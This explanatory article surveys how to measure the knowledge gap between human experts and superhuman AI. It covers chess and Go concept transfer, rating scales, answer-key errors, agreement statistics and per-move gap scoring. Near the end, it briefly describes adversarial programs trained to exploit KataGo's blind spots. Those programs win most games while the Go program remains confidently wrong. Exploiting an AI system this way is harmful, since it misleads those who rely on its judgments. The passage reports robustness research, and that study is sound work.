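# Measuring the knowledge gap between human experts and advanced AI, and how much of it people can learn

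## What the gap is and what can be measured about it

In some fields, AI systems now get better results than the best human experts. The performance gap is the difference in measured results between a specified group of experts and a specified AI system on the same tasks. Some of that difference may come from sheer calculation. The knowledge gap is the part that comes from the system's knowledge or reasoning. People may be able to learn some of it, and the learnable share is the part of a measured gap that teaching closes, beyond any improvement that would have happened without the teaching. Much of the evidence comes from chess and Go, with less from medicine, laboratory tasks and mathematics.

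One chess position shows how the three can differ. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the game, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. In the position, it is White's turn, and White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue with Rxh5, a rook capture on the king's side. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen to White's back row, which reduces the pressure on the king and gives Black time to reorganise. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) explained in their preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, that White cannot break through on the king's side, so the queen heads for c4 and the other pieces regroup on the other side of the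 board. A grandmaster given a fixed amount of time chose Rxh5 and thought it was White's only way to reach equality. By AlphaZero's calculation, White is better after Qc1.

AlphaZero did better by its own evaluation, and the study scored the grandmasters' answers by whether they matched AlphaZero's. One position cannot show whether AlphaZero knows something that grandmasters do not, since the program may only have looked further ahead than a person can in the time. Schut and colleagues speculate that people tend to continue an attack once their pieces are in place for it, while AlphaZero changes plans more freely. Agreeing with Qc1 after seeing the analysis is weak evidence that a grandmaster has learned the idea. The test is whether they find a similar regrouping in a position that is new to them, and all four matched AlphaZero more often on new positions after studying its moves.

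### What people know and what the machine knows

Schut and colleagues draw two overlapping circles. H is the concepts and knowledge that people have, and the abilities these support. M is the same for a machine. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. Here, a machine "knows" something if it represents it internally and uses it, whether or not the machine is conscious.

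Human and AI knowledge can overlap a lot even when the AI isn't trained on human examples. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess, and during training it independently discovered each of the twelve openings people play most (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

An endgame from the preprint illustrates H−M. AlphaZero, playing Black, pushed a pawn in a way that forced a draw. A grandmaster objected that the position was a draw anyway, Black was at no risk, and almost any other move would have left White a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero's training assumes an opponent as strong as itself, so it gains nothing from such "practical play". H−M depends on the machine, though, and other chess programs do play this way. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, has versions for handicap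 games. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes how these versions win by keeping positions so complicated that people eventually overlook something.

The usual example of M−H is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes recollections from people who were there. The move was a shoulder hit, which Go players learn to play on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. David Silver of DeepMind says players now consider the move reasonable and part of Go knowledge. If so, Move 37 is no longer in M−H, and any figure for machine-only knowledge should include the date it was measured.

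The gap must also be defined relative to a stated group of people. H could mean everything in the human record or only what one expert can use during a game, and these differ a great deal. Schut and colleagues used grandmasters' games to represent H. This is sensible, but an idea missing from those games might still be in some analyst's notes.

### Networks, search and self-play

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, arranged in layers. It receives a chess position as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. These intermediate lists are called activations, and in one of AlphaZero's late layers the list has 16,384 entries. Researchers look for AlphaZero's concepts by searching for meaningful directions in the space of these activations.

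The network produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy assigns each move a probability, which ranks the candidate moves. The value estimates the result of the game as a single number from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Tree search uses both outputs to look ahead. From the current position, the program follows a line of moves and replies, favouring moves that the policy rates highly, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not yet visited often. It repeats this many times, and the lines branch out like a tree. It then prefers the move it has visited most. AlphaZero's search is selective. Silver and colleagues report that it examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it defeated, examined 70 million.

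Self-play supplies the training. The network starts with random parameters, plays both sides of a great many games with the help of search, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the value the network predicted, so the first term penalises bad forecasts. The policy is p, and π records how the search distributed its visits among the moves. The second term pulls p towards π, and the last term keeps the parameters θ small. The second term matters most for the knowledge gap, because it trains the network to propose moves that the program once needed a search to find, turning the results of calculation into something like knowledge.

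The knowledge the network gains this way is also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that the same method mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. M is therefore always the knowledge of a particular trained system.

### A common scale for people and programs

Chess measures strength with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the average score per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from an older handbook of the international chess federation, gives a close approximation:

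E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

E is the expected score, and D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. E is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, 0.76 when the player leads by 200 points, and about 0.91 when the player leads by 400.

The predictions are rough. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that the stronger side scored 88.2% in 836 games with a difference of exactly 400 points. A rating also depends on the group of opponents it was earned against. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) cites a chess network that rated 2895 against people in fast online games and 2299 in a tournament against other programs. An AI's rating lead over the world champion therefore means little unless the two have played common opponents.

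A more serious problem is that direct matches cannot measure the size of the gap when an AI is very far ahead. FIDE (2023), which calls its rating scale arbitrary, gives an expected score of 1.0 for any lead above 735 points. If one side wins every game, the results do not determine a rating difference, and FIDE enters 800 as a notional figure.

Handicaps are one way around this. Starting without one of its rooks, Leela won 39 blitz games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. At a club event in Jerusalem, its opponents were much weaker, with an average rating of 2166, but they had 90 minutes each plus increments while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela won 18 of those games, drew 8 and lost 5. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that people play about 600 Elo points better at the longer time limit than at blitz. Even in chess, then, the size of the gap between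 people and an AI depends on how long the people may think.

### Where a machine's lead comes from

Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman results: computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people lack. They call the last two "superhuman knowledge", and the term "knowledge gap" also covers both.

Another of their positions shows the role of computing power. AlphaZero brings its queen into play with Qa1 although Black is threatening to open an attack on White's king. The move is sound only because of a tactical resource a few moves later, and a grandmaster said they would have been really worried about keeping the queens on the board. The idea of activating the queen is familiar, but a person lacks the capacity to check that it is safe.

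Researchers can partly separate what a program's network contributes from what its search adds by switching the search off. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo, a strong Go program, performed like a weak professional when it played its network's preferred move, with a rating of about 2738 on a worldwide list of Go players. Eight simulated continuations per move added roughly 325 points. With 512, its estimated rating was 4500, more than 600 points above the top human. That estimate relies on games between versions of the program, so it assumes that gains against other versions carry over to people. A chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rose from 1,658 points using only its policy (the network's move preferences) to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. Leela's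 network does better without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) mentions online ratings above 2600 for a version that used only the policy, which is clearly below the best people and far above most amateurs.

The search-off figures measure how much a program's strength depends on search during play, not the size of the knowledge gap. They don't show that the networks know less than top professionals or that their whole lead is calculation, because the professionals were still calculating when they played. There is also evidence that Leela's network works out future moves internally, so turning off search does not remove all calculation. And ideas that a machine found through massive computation can still be worth learning. Schut and colleagues point out that a person can learn a plan AlphaZero uncovered, even without its computing capacity.

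### Why games came first

Schut and colleagues give four reasons why chess suits this research. Centuries of recorded games can be used to estimate H. Ideas are easier to check in chess than at the frontier of science or medicine. Ratings apply to both people and programs. And chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for so long that, if machine-only knowledge exists anywhere, it should exist in chess.

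Each advantage weakens outside games. A doctor reading a scan has no opponent and no final score, and the reference diagnosis may be another expert's opinion. Much of what good clinicians know is never written down, so H is harder to determine. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line, but this doesn't measure how well anyone understands the proof. Teaching is also harder. Grandmasters can learn an idea from a handful of positions, while people in other fields may need new vocabulary first. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) gives AlphaFold as an example. This AI system predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, but when the paper was written, its success had not given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

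### Why "how much is learnable" has no single answer

An idea that is very hard to discover can still be fairly easy to learn. Brinkmann and colleagues built a laboratory game in which the best strategy was to accept early losses in order to reach large rewards later. One of the 600 people in groups without machine players discovered it. In all 15 groups that began with machine players, at least one person in the next generation of players learned it. Difficulty of discovery is therefore a poor guide to how much of the gap people can learn, which researchers have to measure by teaching them.

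In the 1980s, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed calling a learning program "ultra-strong" if it could teach people what it had learned and so improve their performance. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) specifies that the learners must do better than people who study the examples by themselves. The study trained participants on electrical circuits and tested them on two related problems. Participants received explanations from an AI pipeline, concise explanations from experts, or no explanations. The AI-generated explanations were not yet good enough. A low score in such a test may reflect poor teaching, so it does not show that people cannot learn the material.

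Learners also need different kinds of teaching. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that an AI would have to adapt its teaching to what each scientist already knows, and Schut and colleagues expect that players below grandmaster level may need something other than example positions. The grandmasters in their study also had a fixed amount of time, and might have learned more with longer. A result from a single course of teaching therefore may not hold for other learners, another teacher or a different amount of time.

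Researchers must also choose what to count. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person can predict how the machine would classify new examples. This test measures agreement with the machine, which could increase without the person getting better at the task. Even two measures of skill can move in opposite directions. Miłosz and colleagues trained a chess network on puzzles alone, and it solved more puzzles but lost roughly 260 Elo points in actual play.

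Even when everyone agrees on the measure, the fraction of the gap that a person closes depends on the units. Suppose a player is rated 600 Elo points below an AI and gains 200 through teaching. On the rating scale, the player has closed a third of the gap. By the expected-score formula, the player's average score against the AI rises from 0.03 to 0.09. Equal players would average 0.5, so the player has closed about 13% of the gap in expected score.

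## Comparing experts with AI and deciding whether a difference matters

Before a test begins, researchers decide which experts take part, how much time and help those experts get, how many attempts the AI gets, and who marks the answers. These choices affect the size of the performance gap, and any one of them can create a gap or remove it.

### Choosing the experts and their conditions

"Expert" can mean the average practitioner, the top specialist or the best team, and an AI may be better than one and worse than another. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* compared an AI with radiologists in Singapore. When the AI disagreed with a radiologist about a mammogram, it was right 67% of the time against junior residents and 55% of the time against consultants.

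Groups of experts are harder to beat than individual experts. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models, all since superseded, on 2,133 written medical cases. The models' pooled diagnoses beat 85% of individual physicians. But pooling the physicians' diagnoses made them more accurate too, so an AI that beats a typical doctor may still know less than a group of doctors. A group is the better comparison for measuring the knowledge gap, because a doctor can already learn from colleagues what they know.

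A careful human baseline takes a lot of work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose and interpret machine-learning experiments. They recruited 24 specialists who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks. Experts and models both had 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and 120 hours overall. The same AI agent wrote the code for both, so coding speed did not count. The score is a ratio of computing times, so a model that reaches a result in half the computing time the best expert attempt needs scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3.

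The scoring favours the experts because it uses their best attempt at each task but averages six runs for a model. A run by Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's attempt, and Jaffe and Sherburn expect that the model would do considerably better with an equal budget.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used a very different human baseline of 424 online workers. They earned £15 an hour, spent about three minutes on each item, and could consult AI tools but not rely on them exclusively. An AI's lead over this group would be weak evidence of its lead over specialists, or over people working without AI.

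The number of attempts also affects the comparison. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered an average of 78.7% of a corrected set of physics questions per attempt, and 91.4% at least once in four attempts. If experts submit one answer each, it is fair to compare their scores with the 78.7%.

Published guidance covers most of these choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and its rules on human baselines would suit most fields. Under it, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the time allowed and spent, the tools, the incentives, the uncertainty in the scores, and any differences between the human and AI tests. McCaslin and colleagues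 warn that small samples are a frequent fault, and that experts without enough time, tools or motivation produce an artificially low baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. Many details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still have a weak baseline.

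### Graders and answer keys

Many tasks have no answer that a computer can check, so people or AI systems must grade the results. Expert graders often disagree, and how much depends on the statistic. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether comments in reviews of research papers were correct. Pairs of graders gave the same verdict on 85.8% of 908 comments. But if most verdicts are the same, graders will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

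κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the observed agreement and p_exp is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these graders kappa was 0.28, which implies that chance would produce about 80% agreement. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.82 for the same verdicts.

AI graders can agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other and still give a different estimate of an effect. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied an AI assistant that checks clinicians' decisions. Agreement on grading those decisions, measured by kappa, was 0.26 between physicians, and 0.28 and 0.31 between physicians and two AI graders. The assistant reduced treatment errors by 12.7% according to the physicians' ratings, but by 21.5% according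 to one AI grader and 19.1% according to the other.

Answer keys don't fully avoid these disagreements, because the experts who write them make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, from fluid flow to black holes. Most apply known techniques to a new case, and the answers are hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Each AI agent got one run, with no limit on cost and up to eight hours for most problems. With web access and the ability to run code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3. The one it failed, which no other agent solved either, was to find a differential equation that matches a plotted curve.

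Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

When experts write an answer key, their mistakes hide part of the gap between experts and AI. If 5% of the key is wrong, a perfect solver scores 95%, losing marks on the questions where it knows better than the key's author. An expert who makes the same mistakes as the author gains marks on those questions. The key hides more of the gap as the AI gets further ahead of the experts.

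Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise the AI's score but never lower it, and it misses any mistake the AI shares with the answer key. A fairer check would also include a random sample of the answers marked right, and the reviewers would not know which answer came from the AI. Using a stronger AI to value each decision, as the Human–AI Gap does, replaces the expert's errors with the AI's. Research mathematics has a better option, since a computer can check a formal proof without an answer key.

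Answer keys are often faulty. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 308 cases from six physics benchmarks in which a model's answer had been marked wrong. The physicists blamed the question or its reference solution in 194 cases, the grading in 95, and the model in only 19. One question left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. In another case, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the second leaves out the flawed questions. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions the model had failed on every attempt, so they could not find wrong answers that the key had accepted.

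No group of experts took the whole TheoPhysEval test, so it does not measure a performance gap directly. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents now match world experts at calculation. Errors in the specialists' solutions support this, but some of the specialists had used AI tools, so the solutions were not purely human work.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect answer key, a score on 50 problems only estimates how the AI would do on others like them. The exact 95% interval for 49 out of 50 runs from about 89.4% to 99.95%. An AI with a true accuracy of 89.4% would have only about a 2.5% chance of solving 49 or more, and one with a true accuracy of 99.95% would have only about a 2.5% chance of missing any. This calculation assumes the problems are a random sample of the field, but they came from specialists whom the organisers knew and invited, and some fields produce checkable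 calculations more readily than others.

Small differences need large tests. Suppose experts answer 80% of items correctly and an AI answers 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each side must answer

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900 items.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, known as the test's power. The items must also be independent, so ten questions about the same patient do not count as ten items.

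Giving the experts and the AI the same items can reduce the number needed. McNemar's test compares the number of items that only the AI got right with the number that only the experts got right. If these make up 10% and 5% of the test, about 470 items are enough to detect the difference.

The same reasoning applies when comparing two AI systems. With web access, Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the TheoPhysEval problems, and Astra solved the same 46 and three more. If the two agents were equally good, there would still be a one in four chance that the same agent solved all three problems on which they differed.

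### Experts' spread, practical effects and changed conditions

A difference between AI and experts can be larger than sampling error and still be smaller than the difference between two experts. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* tested an AI that looks for signs of abnormal heart pumping in chest scans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI scored 0.808, one radiologist scored 0.646 and another scored 0.802, so the AI led by either 0.162 or 0.006. Testing more scans would make the estimate of each lead more precise, but researchers would need to test more radiologists to learn which lead was typical. They should therefore report each expert's score and the share of experts that the AI beat, as Zöller and colleagues did.

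A meaningful difference should also persist when the test changes in a reasonable way. The radiologist who had nearly tied with the AI scored 0.623 on scans from a second source, while the AI scored 0.797. In TheoPhysEval, by contrast, Astra's three-problem lead over Opus disappeared when neither agent could search the web, and each solved 46 problems. A gap that appears under only one set of conditions may still matter, but any claim about it should state those conditions.

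The difference should also affect something people care about. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automatic grader marked as wrong 78 of a model's 1,664 answers about patients' records. A cancer specialist reviewed those 78 and found 48 clinically significant errors, 15 insignificant ones, and 15 correct answers. Clinically significant errors therefore made up about 3% of all answers, compared with the 4.7% that the grader marked wrong.

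Counting errors is not enough if some are worse than others. In the Singapore study, the AI and the consultants disagreed on 319 readings, and the AI was right in 174 of them, just over half. In 157 of the 319, the AI found a cancer that the consultant had missed, while in 66 the consultant found one that the AI had missed. The AI also raised 79 false alarms where the consultants were right, and the consultants raised 17 where the AI was right. Whether the AI did better depends on how many false alarms people will accept for each extra cancer found.

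### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A test with too few items or people will usually find no significant difference, whether or not one exists. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but this alone does not show that the model had no effect. Likewise, if a small teaching study finds no significant difference between the taught group and the control group, the teaching may still have had an effect.

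Suppose experts and an AI each answer 100 separate items and both get 80% right. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +11 percentage points, so the AI could be considerably better or worse than the experts.

To show that two results are practically equal, researchers must choose an equivalence margin before seeing the results. The margin is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. With a margin of 5 points, they can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. The usual method uses a 90% interval because it involves two 5% tests, one at each end. With 100 items per side, the interval is about ±9 points, so even identical scores would not be enough to claim equivalence. If the two sides really are equal, about 1,100 items each would give an 80% chance of showing it.

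The margin for deciding whether a difference matters must be based on the consequences of that difference, which statistics alone cannot determine. For example, a five-point difference may be trivial in a quiz but unacceptable in cancer screening.

TasteVal shows why the whole interval matters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 3.81. The interval includes 1, so the result does not establish a difference from the experts. It does not establish equality either, because the model could be anywhere from about a quarter less efficient than the experts to almost four times as efficient.

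### Equal accuracy with different errors

Two AI systems can be as accurate as an expert but differ greatly in what they could teach that expert. In this invented example, an expert and two AI systems answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 80 right.

| | Both right | Only the expert right | Only the AI right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.75 |
| System B | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

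The performance gap is zero for both systems. System A mostly failed on the same questions as the expert, and it got only four right that the expert got wrong. System B got 16 such questions right, so the expert may have more to learn from it.

In the table, kappa measures whether the expert and the AI are right and wrong on the same questions. If each scores 80%, they will match on 68% of questions by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). System A matches the expert on 92%, so its kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. System B matches on 68%, so its kappa is 0.

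Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret this use of kappa in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two sides are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers that one side would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the same overlap. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%.

Kappa works badly when an AI is far more accurate than the experts. If one side makes no errors and the other makes some, kappa is 0. If experts score 80% and an AI scores 98%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.15, even if the experts miss every question the AI misses. In such cases, the four counts in the table are more informative.

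*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* compared how 12 radiologists and two AI models identified mistakes in radiology reports, using kappa to measure agreement beyond what chance would produce. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, had kappas of 0.42 to 0.57 with the radiologists when its instructions contained no examples, and 0.09 to 0.45 when they contained a few. The radiologists' kappas with each other ranged from 0.02 to 0.66. DeepSeek-R1 differed from the radiologists no more than some of them differed from each other, and adding examples changed how closely it matched them.

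*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) found a similar overlap in diagnosis. It attributes this to kappa, which considers only each side's first-choice diagnosis and is too coarse to separate the models reliably. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared vision models with ordinary observers instead of experts, and reports kappas of 0.54 to 0.59 for the strongest models, higher than for the average pair of people.

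Kappa for right and wrong answers also ignores what kind of mistake each side makes. *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* compared radiologists with an AI at judging how far tumours had spread. The radiologists made eight errors, seven of which were overestimates. The AI made nine, with four overestimates and five underestimates. A doctor might learn from this difference to be less cautious in borderline cases, but it can't be seen in the total number of errors.

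Cases that only experts or only AI get right help show what knowledge the other lacks. In Zöller and colleagues' study, when a language model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. People therefore had at least some of the knowledge that the model needed but did not use. Cases that everyone misses are harder to interpret. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested five AI systems on 150 primary-care cases. All five missed the diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who answered missed it too. These cases may have been too hard for everyone, or the answer key may have been wrong.

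Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, want hospitals to record four counts before they adopt an AI: cases where both the clinician and the AI are right, only the clinician is wrong, only the AI is wrong, and both are wrong. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the AI is wrong in 6%, and both are wrong in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases, so shared errors are about twice as common as expected by chance. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.10 because both are usually right. A hospital that looked only at kappa could therefore overlook the shared errors.

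Amoei and colleagues also propose that hospitals set a limit in advance, such as 1.2 times the chance rate, and approve the AI only if the whole confidence interval falls below it. This follows the same logic as an equivalence margin and is just as demanding. At these error rates, an AI whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no one who has published the four counts for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

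## Scoring each human decision against a stronger AI

Even when an AI wins every game, individual decisions can show how far behind human experts are and whether they are catching up. A player who always loses makes some moves that are nearly as good as the AI's and others that are much worse, and a strong enough AI can estimate how much each one weakened the player's position.

### Why ratings say little at a distance

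AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from self-play, reached a rating of 5,185 in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) compares this with about 3,600 to 3,800 for top professionals. The highest rating any human had reached on the worldwide list goratings.org was 3,877 in May 2024, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). For a human rated 3,900, the expected score against AlphaGo Zero is

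E = 1 / (1 + 10^((5185 − 3900)/400)) ≈ 1/1,632

or about one point in 1,600 games. Nobody will play enough games to check this. The forecast is also fragile, since using 3,877 instead of 3,900 changes it to one point in about 1,860.

The two ratings also come from different pools of opponents, and linking the pools involves a lot of guesswork. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimated that one version of AlphaZero would be rated 3,813, 3,419 or 3,174 on the human list, depending on which weaker program was used to link them. The highest estimate would put it close to the best player in the world, and the lowest at around 300th.

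*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) overstates Stockfish's chance of beating Magnus Carlsen, putting it at 99.9% for a lead of 700 rating points. The Elo formula gives Stockfish an expected score of about 98%, and its chance of winning cannot be higher than that.

### The Human–AI Gap

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, proposed a score for single decisions. A player faces a position S and makes a move. The researchers give the same position to a stronger AI, which picks its own move. The AI then estimates the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves, and the difference is the Human–AI Gap:

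Gap(S) = V(S after the AI's move) − V(S after the human's move)

V is the estimated chance of winning, and both values come from the same AI. If the human plays the AI's move, the gap is zero.

Suppose the AI gives the player a 56% chance of winning after its own move and 52.5% after the move the player made. The gap is 3.5 percentage points. If another player in the same position chooses a move that leaves a 44% chance, the gap is 12 points. If a third chooses a move that leaves a 55.8% chance, the gap is 0.2 points. None of them matched the AI, so a score that only counts matches would treat the three moves as equally bad.

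Subtracting also lets us compare moves from different positions. If a player is losing badly, their best move may be worth only 10%. If they play one worth 9%, the gap is 1 percentage point, and the earlier moves that ruined the position do not count against them.

Shin and colleagues scored 1,357,523 moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020, using the open-source program Leela Zero as the stronger AI. The average gap was 3.49 points and the median was 1.68. The gap was 0.39 points or less for a quarter of the moves, and 4.51 or more for another quarter.

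The average is twice the median because most moves lose little compared with the AI's choice, while a few blunders, which can lose tens of points, pull up the average. The difference between the two measures matters in a 2020 cheating case, in which a 13-year-old professional used an AI during an online match and later confessed. Over her first 50 moves in that match, her average gap was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other matches. The medians were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.75. The AI seems to have helped mostly by preventing large errors. Teaching could have a similar effect, so a study that reports only the median might miss most of the benefit.

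The gaps in a single game add up to far more than 100 points. The matches lasted 216 moves on average, so each player made about 108 moves and lost roughly 377 points, most of which they regained through the opponent's errors. The difference between the two players' totals decides the game. In the first 150 moves, the average gap was 3.43 points for eventual winners and 3.88 for losers. Over 75 moves each, that difference of 0.45 adds up to about 34 points, enough to raise the winner's chance of winning from 50% to about 84%.

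The average gap grows after the opening, peaks in the middle of the game and then shrinks. Shin and colleagues suggest two reasons. Early on, the stones are far apart and seldom affect each other, but later they clash, and players must work out which groups will survive. Towards the end, few sensible moves remain, so people find the best one more often. The scale may also contribute to this decline, since even a poor move barely changes the chance of winning once the game is decided. The peak may simply reflect how much calculation counts in the middle game, so it does not show that professionals lack the most knowledge there. After strong Go programs became public, professionals improved mainly in their first 50 moves.

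### Matching moves and losing pawns

The share of moves that match the AI's is the simplest alternative to the gap. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), a study of chess players, used this share as its main measure. Calculating it requires only the AI's first choice, so errors in the exact values the AI assigns to moves matter less. But it gives no credit for an equally good alternative, and it counts a slight mistake the same as a disastrous one.

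In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. Each move's score was 100 minus the gap between it and KataGo's choice, so higher scores meant better moves. About 40% of the moves matched KataGo's choice. Counting only matches would give the other 60% a score of zero, although they ranged from near-perfect moves to blunders.

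Chess players usually measure the loss in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) gives an example in which Black captures a pawn on b2 with the queen. The program rates White 1.14 pawns ahead after the capture and 0.95 ahead after the program's own choice, so the loss from the capture is 0.19 pawns, or 19 centipawns.

A centipawn is not worth the same amount everywhere. Losing a pawn in a level game may lose the game, but a player who is already far ahead will probably win anyway. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tests AI chess commentary, therefore converts the program's evaluation into a chance of winning before judging a move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, use this standard conversion, where c is the player's advantage in centipawns:

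win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c))

In a level position, losing 100 centipawns reduces the chance of winning from 50% to about 41%. For a player who is 1,000 centipawns ahead, the same loss reduces it from 97.5% to 96.5%, about one-ninth as much. Converting centipawns to chances of winning makes the chess measure work the same way as the Human–AI Gap.

The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish to score over 11.6 million moves by elite chess players and their opponents from 1985 to 2021. Among the leading players over 65, centipawn losses tended to be smaller in years when the best available program was stronger (a correlation of −0.62), but the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice was only weakly correlated with program strength (0.18).

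### The AI as competitor and judge

The same AI supplies the better move and estimates how much better it is, so its misjudgments can unfairly lower a human's score. Shin and colleagues found one such fault in their own data. Go gives White extra points because Black moves first, and Leela Zero used the Chinese rule for this while the professionals played under other rules. A player could therefore make the right move in a close endgame and still receive a poor score. The researchers left out moves after the 150th when they compared winners with losers.

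A judge can also be badly wrong about a position unlike those in its training. *Adversarial Policies* describes 250 games in which KataGo, playing without search, faced a program trained to exploit its weaknesses. After its last move in each game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of the games. More search does not fully solve the problem. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, used a similar program's strategy to beat KataGo and Leela Zero while they searched 100,000 positions per move. Professionals rarely reach such positions against each other, so these errors probably distort few of the Korean scores. They would matter more in a field where unusual cases are common.

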